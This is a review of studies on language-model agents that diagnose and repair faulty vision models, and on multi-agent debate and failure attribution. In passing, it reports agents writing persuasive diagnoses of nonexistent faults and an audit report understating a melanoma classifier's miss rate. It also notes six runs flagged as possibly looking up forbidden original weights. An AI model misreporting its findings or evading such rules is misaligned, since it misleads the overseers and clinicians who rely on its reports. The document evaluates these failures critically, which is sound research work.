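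Some faults changed the images before they reached the model, by reversing the colour channels, inverting the brightness or rotating the images 90 degrees. Others changed the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For example, the researchers flipped the model's kernels, which are small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides over the image, or shuffled the channels that carry information from one layer to the next. A few faults changed only the outputs, for example by putting box coordinates in the wrong order.

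The agent received the faulty model's weights, a few hundred labelled images from the new system and some unlabelled ones. It could read the weights freely but could run the model only 50 times, on at most 200 images each time (500 for classification). It had no copy of the original model and couldn't retrain. In every round after the first, it was told that the model might have no fault, one fault or several. At the end it had to submit a verdict, a diagnosis and a change to the weights. Changing the weights can also correct a fault in the images. For instance, if the red and blue channels are swapped, the agent can swap the matching weights in the first layer.

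Li and colleagues calculated the result on separate images that the agent never saw:

recovery = (score after the change − score with the fault) / (score of the intact model − score with the fault)

If the intact model scores 78%, the faulty one 48% and the repaired one 75%, the repair has regained 27 of the 30 points lost, so recovery is 27/30 = 0.9. A model counted as repaired if its recovery was at least 0.8.

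| Test | Faulty models repaired | Faulty models declared healthy | Healthy models changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, agent told that a fault exists | 41 of 42 | 1 | – |
| Classification, agent not told | 14 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| ViT-B/16, with and without extra reference data | 12 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Segmentation, first round | 15 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, harder faults | 11 of 18 | 0 | – |
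| Object detection | 7 of 15 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, unpublished weights | 8 of 9 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, unfamiliar faults | 15 of 15 | 0 | – |
| Total | 123 of 162 | 12 | 0 of 21 |

The agent succeeded much less often in the second classification round than in the first, partly because it no longer knew that a fault existed and partly because the faults were smaller or came in pairs.

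Li and colleagues used the round with unpublished weights to test whether the agent had remembered the public versions of these models. They trained the segmentation model further and rearranged its internal channels in a way that doesn't change its output. The agent still repaired eight of nine faulty models, so it can't have relied on remembered values, though it may have used general knowledge of what such networks look like.

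### How the agent found the faults

Many convolutional networks contain normalisation layers, which store the average and the variance that each channel had during training. The agent compared these stored values with the values it measured on the new images. The researchers summarise the difference for each layer as:

deviation = median over channels of |log(measured variance / stored variance)|

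A measured variance 1.1 times the stored one gives a deviation of about 0.1, and a variance three times the stored one gives a deviation of 1.1. If the first eight layers have deviations near 0.1 and the ninth has 1.1, the fault probably lies just before the ninth layer.

In the object detector, two of three agents found a fault from the weights alone. The researchers had added 6 to the detector's bias for "background", a fixed amount that goes into the score for that class. In training, each image changes the biases in proportion to:

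- probability of the class − 1, for the correct class
- probability of the class, for every other class

The probabilities add up to 1, so these terms add up to 0. Training therefore leaves the sum of the biases close to its starting value, which is usually near zero. The agents found that the biases summed to 6.03, with the whole excess in the background class. They subtracted the excess, which restored the detector completely.

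### The agent and a script

These results don't yet show that the job needs an agent. Li and colleagues had prepared a set of simple repair scripts before the first run, and on the faults those scripts covered, the agent did no better. After the main rounds they wrote a stronger script, using what they had learned from the agent's solutions. It finds suspicious layers from the deviations, tries a list of possible repairs and keeps one only if it raises the score by at least a point on both halves of the labelled images. They ran it on the segmentation and detection models:

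| Fault | Models | Repaired by the script | Repaired by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation: five single faults | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Segmentation: three faults with small losses | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Segmentation: inverted image and wrong weight order | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Segmentation: shuffled channels and a flipped kernel | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Segmentation: flipped kernels, stored values recalculated | 3 | 3 | 3 |
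| Detection: two output faults | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Detection: flipped kernels | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Detection: shuffled channels | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Detection: stored averages and variances reset | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 48 | 30 | 33 |
| Segmentation: five unfamiliar faults | 15 | 4 | 15 |

A difference of three models in 48 is too small to show that either is better. The script also always gives the same answer and is faster than an agent run, which can take up to an hour.

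The last row shows that the agent can also diagnose faults that are on no script's list. Li and colleagues invented five such faults, including reversing the sign of a layer's weights and exchanging pairs of classes. The agent correctly diagnosed all 15 models with these faults, typically running each only four times. For the reversed sign, it noticed that the measured averages were the negatives of the stored ones while the variances matched. For the exchanged classes, it compared the model's main output with a second output used in training.

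The researchers chose these faults because the script didn't cover them, so the comparison favours the agent. The script could have repaired them too with five more entries on its list. The agent's advantage is that nobody has to think of the fault beforehand. A team could use an agent for a new kind of fault and then add the solution to its own script. If the team still has the original model, it would be simpler to run the same images through the original and current systems before trying either.

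### Where the repairs failed

All 12 faulty models that the agent declared healthy lacked a reliable record of normal behaviour. ViT-B/16 has no stored averages and variances to provide one. Without such a record, the agent had to detect faults from accuracy alone. With 500 labelled images and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is ±4 points, and the four faults the agent missed in the second classification round lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.6 points.

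Li and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the agent measurements from the intact ViT-B/16 on other images. The agent then repaired 8 of 12 faulty models and missed none, compared with 4 repaired and 4 missed without the measurements. The measurements make it fairly easy to detect a fault but harder to identify it. A simple alarm based on them flagged all 12 faulty models, but also one of three healthy ones, while three scripts that received the same measurements repaired none of the 12.

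The object detector stores averages and variances, but they don't match its behaviour even when it is intact. Replacing them with values measured on the new images lowers its average precision from 0.38 to about 0.12. The agent repaired flipped kernels in every classifier and segmentation model where they were the only fault, but in none of the three detectors. Li and colleagues think the misleading stored values explain the failure on detectors, although they didn't test this directly.

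Shuffled channels are also difficult because the agent can find the shuffled layer without knowing how to repair it. Flipping a flipped kernel again restores it, but a shuffled layer can have 256 channels, and the agent must work out where each one belongs. In the segmentation model, the agent found the shuffled layer in all three runs but restored the order in only one. In the other two, it switched off the damaged part of the network, which recovered less than 30% of the lost performance.

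When a model had two faults, the larger one often hid the smaller. Twelve runs on ViT-B/16 and the segmentation model combined shuffled channels with a flipped kernel, and the agent never found the flipped kernel. After dealing with the shuffled channels, it attributed the remaining performance loss to chance or to the new images.

An agent can identify a fault but be unable to repair it fully because the necessary information is gone. When the researchers reset some of the detector's stored averages and variances, the agent recognised the problem every time. But the original values came from the training images, and estimates from the new images recovered only 59% to 72% of the lost performance.

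### What makes a test of an agent informative

An agent can write a convincing diagnosis of a fault that doesn't exist. In four runs of the repair study, the agent reported a normal property of the published model as a fault. Li and colleagues ignored the agent's claims when they calculated recovery, so a persuasive report couldn't improve the result.

The diagnoses are harder to score than the repairs. The AI coding assistant that ran the experiments judged each diagnosis against written criteria and the known answer. It rated 124 diagnoses of faulty models as correct, and 115 of those models were repaired. Another 25 models had partly correct diagnoses, and 8 of them were repaired. None of the 13 models with wrong diagnoses were repaired. A second AI judge agreed on 154 of the 156 diagnoses it checked. The two judges may share blind spots, and no group of people repeated the check, but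 the total of 123 repaired models doesn't depend on either judge.

A successful repair also doesn't prove that the diagnosis was complete. When a classifier had both an inverted image and a wrong weight order, correcting the inversion alone could recover 92% to 97% of the lost performance. The model then counted as repaired even though the weight order was still wrong. The repair and the diagnosis therefore need separate scores.

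Tests of a diagnostic agent need to include healthy models, because an agent that always reports a fault would never miss one. The repair study included 21 healthy models, and the agent changed none of them. That is encouraging, but an agent that wrongly changes 10% of healthy models would still have an 11% chance of leaving all 21 alone. A 10% error rate on healthy models matters when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deployed models are faulty and the agent detects 46 of them. If it also raises an alarm on 95 of the 950 healthy models, about two thirds of its alarms are false.

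The agent repaired all 15 models in the first segmentation round, but the later script repaired the same 15, so this result is not strong evidence for using agents. Ordinary retraining on the labelled images lowered the accuracy of healthy classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points, whereas none of the agent's changes lowered a score by more than a small fraction of a point.

The repair study used only one agent model and only three examples of each fault type per vision model. Written rules prohibited the agent from looking up the original weights, but no technical barrier prevented it. A later check of the records flagged six runs as doubtful. Without those runs, the agent repaired 120 of 158 models.

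### Why natural shifts are harder to check

When researchers plant a fault, they can use the intact model's accuracy to work out how much a perfect repair would restore. They have no such reference for a natural shift. If an X-ray model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% at a new hospital, the images there may be harder, and perhaps no model could exceed 80%. In that case, an agent that raised accuracy to 79% would have recovered four of the five possible points, but only four of fifteen if measured against the old 90%. Researchers can roughly estimate the achievable accuracy by training a model on labelled images from the new hospital, as in the wheat experiment from WILDS.

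The cause is also harder to confirm. Researchers can plant one fault and leave everything else the same, but a new hospital may bring new scanners, patients and annotators at once. If an agent attributes the loss to the scanner and correcting for it raises accuracy, the correction may have worked for another reason. SAIA's findings about CLIP and YOLOv8 are hard to confirm too, because nobody has a list of the attributes these models depend on.

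Researchers could make a more realistic test by changing one real condition at a time, such as the scanner or the annotators, and giving the agent the results without saying what changed. The researchers would know the correct answer, and the images and labels would still come from real hospitals. Some cases should contain no change, so that the test also counts false alarms.

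## Is a diagnosis more reliable when several models cooperate?

Several models can diagnose a vision model more reliably than one if they make different mistakes or collect new evidence. Instances of the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little. Debate between models has raised accuracy on logic puzzles, but on medical questions, teams of models often did worse than a strong model alone. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) uses a debate to plan tests of medical vision models. The paper reports that the debate helps, but does not compare results with and without it.

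### Why independent errors matter

An agent working alone may settle on its first idea and must then find any mistake itself. In a team, one model can propose a cause and another can look for gaps in the argument. In multi-agent debate, several language-model instances propose, criticise and revise answers before they accept one.

A vote can help even without any discussion. Suppose three judges each decide whether a new scanner caused a drop in accuracy, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are right is:

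0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

If several models are each right 70% of the time and always make the same errors, their majority vote is also right only 70% of the time. Voting can't make up for weak models either. If three independent models are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35% of the time.

Real models fall somewhere between independent and identical errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had language models decide which of two answers was better. They asked each model several times and took a majority vote. Their measure of dependence, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes on each question are either all right or all wrong. For three judges who are each right 70% of the time, their formula gives:

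| ρ | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.3 | 73.2% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models. At these values, three votes are hardly better than one. Predictions of the votes' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independence and 0.8 points when they used the measured ρ. Votes that combined different models were also less accurate than independence would predict.

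*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. If they picked wrong options at random, they would agree a third of the time on four-option questions. Agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Three highly accurate models from different companies may therefore still share many errors.

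Neither study tested diagnoses of vision models, but the same problem could easily arise there. Language models may have read the same papers reporting that stain varies between hospitals. They might then all attribute a drop in accuracy to stain when new annotators caused it.

### How ModelAuditor plans an audit

ModelAuditor checks a medical image classifier before deployment. The user supplies the trained classifier and a set of labelled source images, and the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs the audit:

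1. It asks the user about the task, for example whether some classes are rare and whether a missed disease is worse than a false alarm.
2. Two instances of the model debate which performance measures to use. A proposer suggests a set, a critic points out omissions, and the main agent mediates until there are no more objections.
3. The main agent asks where the classifier will be used, including questions about scanners, lighting, image compression and patients.
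4. A proposer and a critic debate which of 22 simulated shifts to apply, and how strongly.
5. A program applies these shifts to a sample of the images, by default 10%, and measures the classifier's performance under each one.
6. The main agent writes a report on likely failures and suggests ways to alter the training images so that the classifier copes better. The user can then ask questions.

An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about $0.50.

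The debate can affect what the audit finds. In a debate about skin images, one model instance proposed testing JPEG quality levels of 65, 75 and 85. The other replied that heavy compression was unlikely because the user had described the images as similar in quality. They settled on 85, 90 and 95, so a classifier that fails only under heavy compression would pass the test.

The list of shifts limits the audit more than the debate does. It includes changes in brightness, hue, blur, zoom and rotation, but nothing that imitates a hospital marker, a different disease frequency or a new labelling rule, so the two instances can't choose a test for these causes. Kuhn and Buettner accept that simulated shifts can never be exhaustive and recommend continuous monitoring after release.

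### How much performance the advice recovers

Kuhn and Buettner retrained four networks with the image alterations that ModelAuditor recommended. For comparison, they trained the same networks without alterations and with AutoAugment, a standard set of alterations developed for ImageNet. They used three tasks:

- **Histopathology:** the networks look for tumours in the Camelyon17 patches, with a new hospital as the target.
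- **Chest X-rays:** the source is the CheXpert collection and the target is ChestX-ray14, which comes from other hospitals.
- **Dermatology:** the source is a clinic in Vienna and the target is a practice in Australia.

The table gives averages over the four networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on patches with and without tumour.

| Task and measure | Source, no alterations | Target, no alterations | Target, AutoAugment | Target, ModelAuditor |
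|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histopathology, balanced accuracy | 98.8% | 86.1% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 0.781 | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Dermatology, AUC | – | 0.785 | 0.730 | 0.809 |

ModelAuditor's advice gave the best average on all three tasks. But in histopathology and on chest X-rays, AutoAugment achieved most of the same improvement without any audit. In histopathology, the two methods were nearly equal for VGG-19, one of the four networks, at 96.2% and 96.3%. The advice made the most difference in dermatology, where AutoAugment lowered the AUC of three of the four networks.

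Kuhn and Buettner state that the advice recovers 15–25% of the lost performance, but this doesn't match their detailed results. As in the repair study, the recovered share is the improvement divided by the original loss, here the gap between the source and target scores.

In histopathology, ResNet-50 scored 98.9% on the source data. Its score on the target data rose from 87.1% to 95.3%, recovering 70% of the loss. The other three networks recovered 29%, 60% and 61%. The "15%" may refer to percentage points, since the largest improvement was 14.7 points.

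On chest X-rays, two networks recovered more than 100% by this measure. The vision transformer's AUC on the target rose from 0.718 to 0.773, above its original source AUC of 0.767. Its source AUC also rose, to 0.803, so part of the gain was a general improvement largely unrelated to the shift. The share recovered can't be calculated for dermatology because the researchers trained on all the Vienna images, leaving none to measure source performance.

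### What the debate contributes

The retraining tests compare whole training methods, so they can't show whether the debate improved the advice. Kuhn and Buettner write that debate increased accuracy and interpretability, but neither their main text nor their appendix includes a run without it. Testing this would take little extra work. One instance would choose the measures and shifts alone, with the instructions and everything else unchanged.

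The researchers also report that the measures ModelAuditor chose always matched an expert's choice. But its instructions contain rules from Metrics Reloaded, a published guide to choosing performance measures. One rule is to use balanced accuracy when some classes are rare. The researchers checked ModelAuditor's choices against the same guide, and a single instance might follow such rules equally well.

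The proposer and the critic are the same language model, so they may overlook the same things. The debate also ends before the tests begin. A single thread then interprets the results and writes the report, and no critic checks it.

An audit of a well-known melanoma classifier shows why such a check would be useful. The classifier missed 41% of melanomas in the original images and 53% after modest changes in brightness. Yet according to ModelAuditor's report, it would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. Kuhn and Buettner repeat this figure in their text, although by their own measurements the classifier would miss more than half.

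The same audit predicted problems with lighting and with lesions that are small or off-centre. Kuhn and Buettner then tested the classifier on Fitzpatrick17, a collection from other hospitals, and the classifier's AUC fell by more than 15%. The drop fits the prediction but doesn't show which problem caused it, because these photographs differ from the training images in lighting, contrast and cropping, and many also show hair, ears or clothing. Researchers could separate the causes by cropping the photographs around the lesion without changing the brightness, correcting the brightness without cropping, and measuring how much of the loss each correction removes.

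In another test, a fresh instance of ModelAuditor examined the vision transformer retrained for histopathology and concluded that the network would perform consistently across scanners and preparation methods. The retraining had helped a great deal, but the network's balanced accuracy was still only 88.4% at the new hospital, compared with 98.1% on familiar images.

### Debate on logic puzzles

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied debate on puzzles with known solutions. Some characters in each puzzle always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either, and the agents must work out who is who. The agents, usually three, first answered alone, then discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers.

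Individual agents solved 35% of the four-character puzzles before the debate and 77% after it. On the eight-character puzzles, they improved from 23% to 45%. The exchange of arguments may not account for all of these gains, because every agent also had a second attempt at the puzzle, and in mixed teams the weaker agents could copy the strongest.

The ability of the models mattered most. Teams of different strong models did slightly better than three copies of one strong model, while extra rounds of debate made no significant difference. Larger teams were more accurate, but Wu and colleagues enlarged them by adding the strongest model, so team size may not explain the improvement.

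Debate usually failed to correct an agent that started in a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34% of such cases, GPT-5 mini in 30% and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 4%. Agents that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate. When Qwen3-4B debated with the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose 24 points from the first round to the final decision, reaching 89.7%. But the pair was no better than GLM-5.1 alone, which scored 90.0%. Pairs of top models, or of models from the same family, gained at most five points. Even these gains are uncertain, because the software recorded the answer "A" whenever it couldn't parse a first-round verdict, and nobody logged how often that happened.

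Debate suits logic puzzles because agents can check every argument against the rules. Two agents that disagree about whether a scanner or a new annotator caused a performance loss can't settle the question without a test. Debate may therefore help less in vision diagnosis than on puzzles, and agents may still adopt a wrong majority answer.

### False consensus in medical teams

A false consensus is agreement that doesn't come from independent checks of the evidence. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for it in six systems in which language models play medical specialists and discuss a case. The systems answered questions about medical texts and images. Some teams of models were more accurate than a single model, but many scored lower when the single model was already strong.

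Another language model, the auditor, searched the discussions of 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure. The table gives seven of them.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views and don't re-examine the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent doesn't use the knowledge of its assigned specialty | 42.7% |
| The final decision gives an agent extra weight because of its role | 28.8% |
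| The system contradicts its own earlier view | 18.5% |
| An agent makes an unsupported statement about the text or image | 16.6% |
| The final answer ignores contradictions in the reasoning | 5.5% |
| A wrong consensus overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

The 98.4% figure overstates the problem. A case counts if the failure occurs anywhere in the discussion, and an agent may repeat its first view because that view is right. The auditor was also too strict. Medical experts reviewed 200 examples that it had flagged as failures and 200 that it hadn't. They disagreed with the auditor on 48 of the flagged examples and six of the others, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

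An early misreading can influence the whole discussion. In one pathology case, an agent chose the right option but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp and concluded that the image showed an operation. The later discussion reinforced this mistake. On one set of radiology questions, unsupported statements appeared in 36% of cases.

These systems are closer to vision diagnosis than logic puzzles are, because many of the questions concern images. But each team answered a question about one case, while a diagnostic agent can run a model on hundreds of images. The risk that one agent will build on another's mistake is similar. Suppose one agent reports that blur causes a model's errors, although the model fails equally often on sharp images. A second agent can't notice the mistake unless it sees the images and the scores as well as the report.

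### More agents or more information?

A team of agents often has more information than the single model it is compared with, and that may be why it does better. In *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of extra information from the effect of cooperation. Their system advises on how to check medical prediction models for unfairness towards groups of patients with early-onset colorectal cancer. One agent summarises which groups have worse outcomes, and another uses the summary to recommend fairness measures.

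In the full system, the first agent can search 39 medical papers and the second can search a library of fairness measures. Ionescu and colleagues compared this system with the same agents without search, and with language models that had neither search nor the agent framework. They scored each output by its similarity to a text that experts had reviewed, where 1 is the highest similarity. Each figure is an average of 100 runs.

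| Task and size of the language model | Plain model | Agents without search | Agents with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, 8 billion parameters | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.802 |
| Summary, 20 billion | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Summary, 120 billion | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Recommendation, 8 billion | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.686 |
| Recommendation, 20 billion | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| Recommendation, 120 billion | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.733 |

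Most of the improvement came from the search. Without it, the agents scored significantly lower than the plain model in three of the six comparisons and significantly higher in only one.

The study has limits as evidence about cooperation. It never compares one agent with two, since every condition changed both agents. Text similarity is also a poor measure of correctness, because "use this measure" and "don't use this measure" are similar sentences. The agents only give advice about an audit, without testing any model. Still, Ionescu and colleagues give a reason to suspect that ModelAuditor's built-in guide contributes more to its performance than its debate does.

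A second instance of the language model is more useful if it produces new evidence, as in SAIA's self-reflection stage. Both instances may reach the same wrong conclusion, but the vision model's scores on new test images can still contradict it.

### Finding the agent that made the mistake

When a team of models reaches a wrong diagnosis, its developers need to know what to correct. Suppose ModelAuditor never tests a change in stain colour, and the classifier later fails because of one. The user didn't mention the new stain, the proposer left out the hue shift, the critic didn't object, and the main agent closed the debate. A correction at any of these points might have led to the right test.

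*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) calls an agent's mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If a failure has several decisive mistakes, the paper treats the earliest as the cause. By this rule, the proposer is responsible for the missing stain test, although the critic could also have prevented the failure.

Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, on tasks such as finding information on the web. Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table averages the results over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

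| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helps to find the agent at fault, but the exact step is easy to miss in a long one. Even the best method was barely better than chance at finding the step, and all three methods almost always failed in logs of more than 90 steps. Using the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not solve the problem. ModelAuditor's debates are much shorter, which should make the search easier.

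*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single cause. In its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16% of the steps that at least one expert marked, and just one expert marked 56% of them. For example, one expert might blame an agent for not searching the web first, while another accepts that it began by writing code.

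In MP-Bench, language models therefore rank the steps. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the steps that most experts marked are near the top. With three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from a hand-built system and 0.79 on shorter logs from automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at this task than they are. But they also used newer models and a different score, so the results don't show how much of the improvement is due to the benchmark.

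Combining different models improved the rankings. To combine them, In and colleagues counted how many models marked each step, without having the models debate. One run each of three models scored up to 0.50 on the hand-built system and 0.82 on the generated ones, compared with at most 0.49 and 0.79 for ten runs of a single model. Independent diagnoses from different model families are therefore a sensible first choice for a team that wants a second opinion on a vision model, although the study didn't test them on images.

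The experts in both benchmarks judged from the logs what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Developers of a diagnostic team can often test this directly. In the stain example, they can add the hue shift to the proposer's list, keep the earlier conversation unchanged and run the rest of the audit again. Because a language model's answers vary, they should run it several times with the correction and several times without it. The omission mattered if the corrected runs identify the weakness more often. They can then make the same comparison with a critic that objects to the missing shift, to find out whether changing the critic's instructions would also have prevented the failure.
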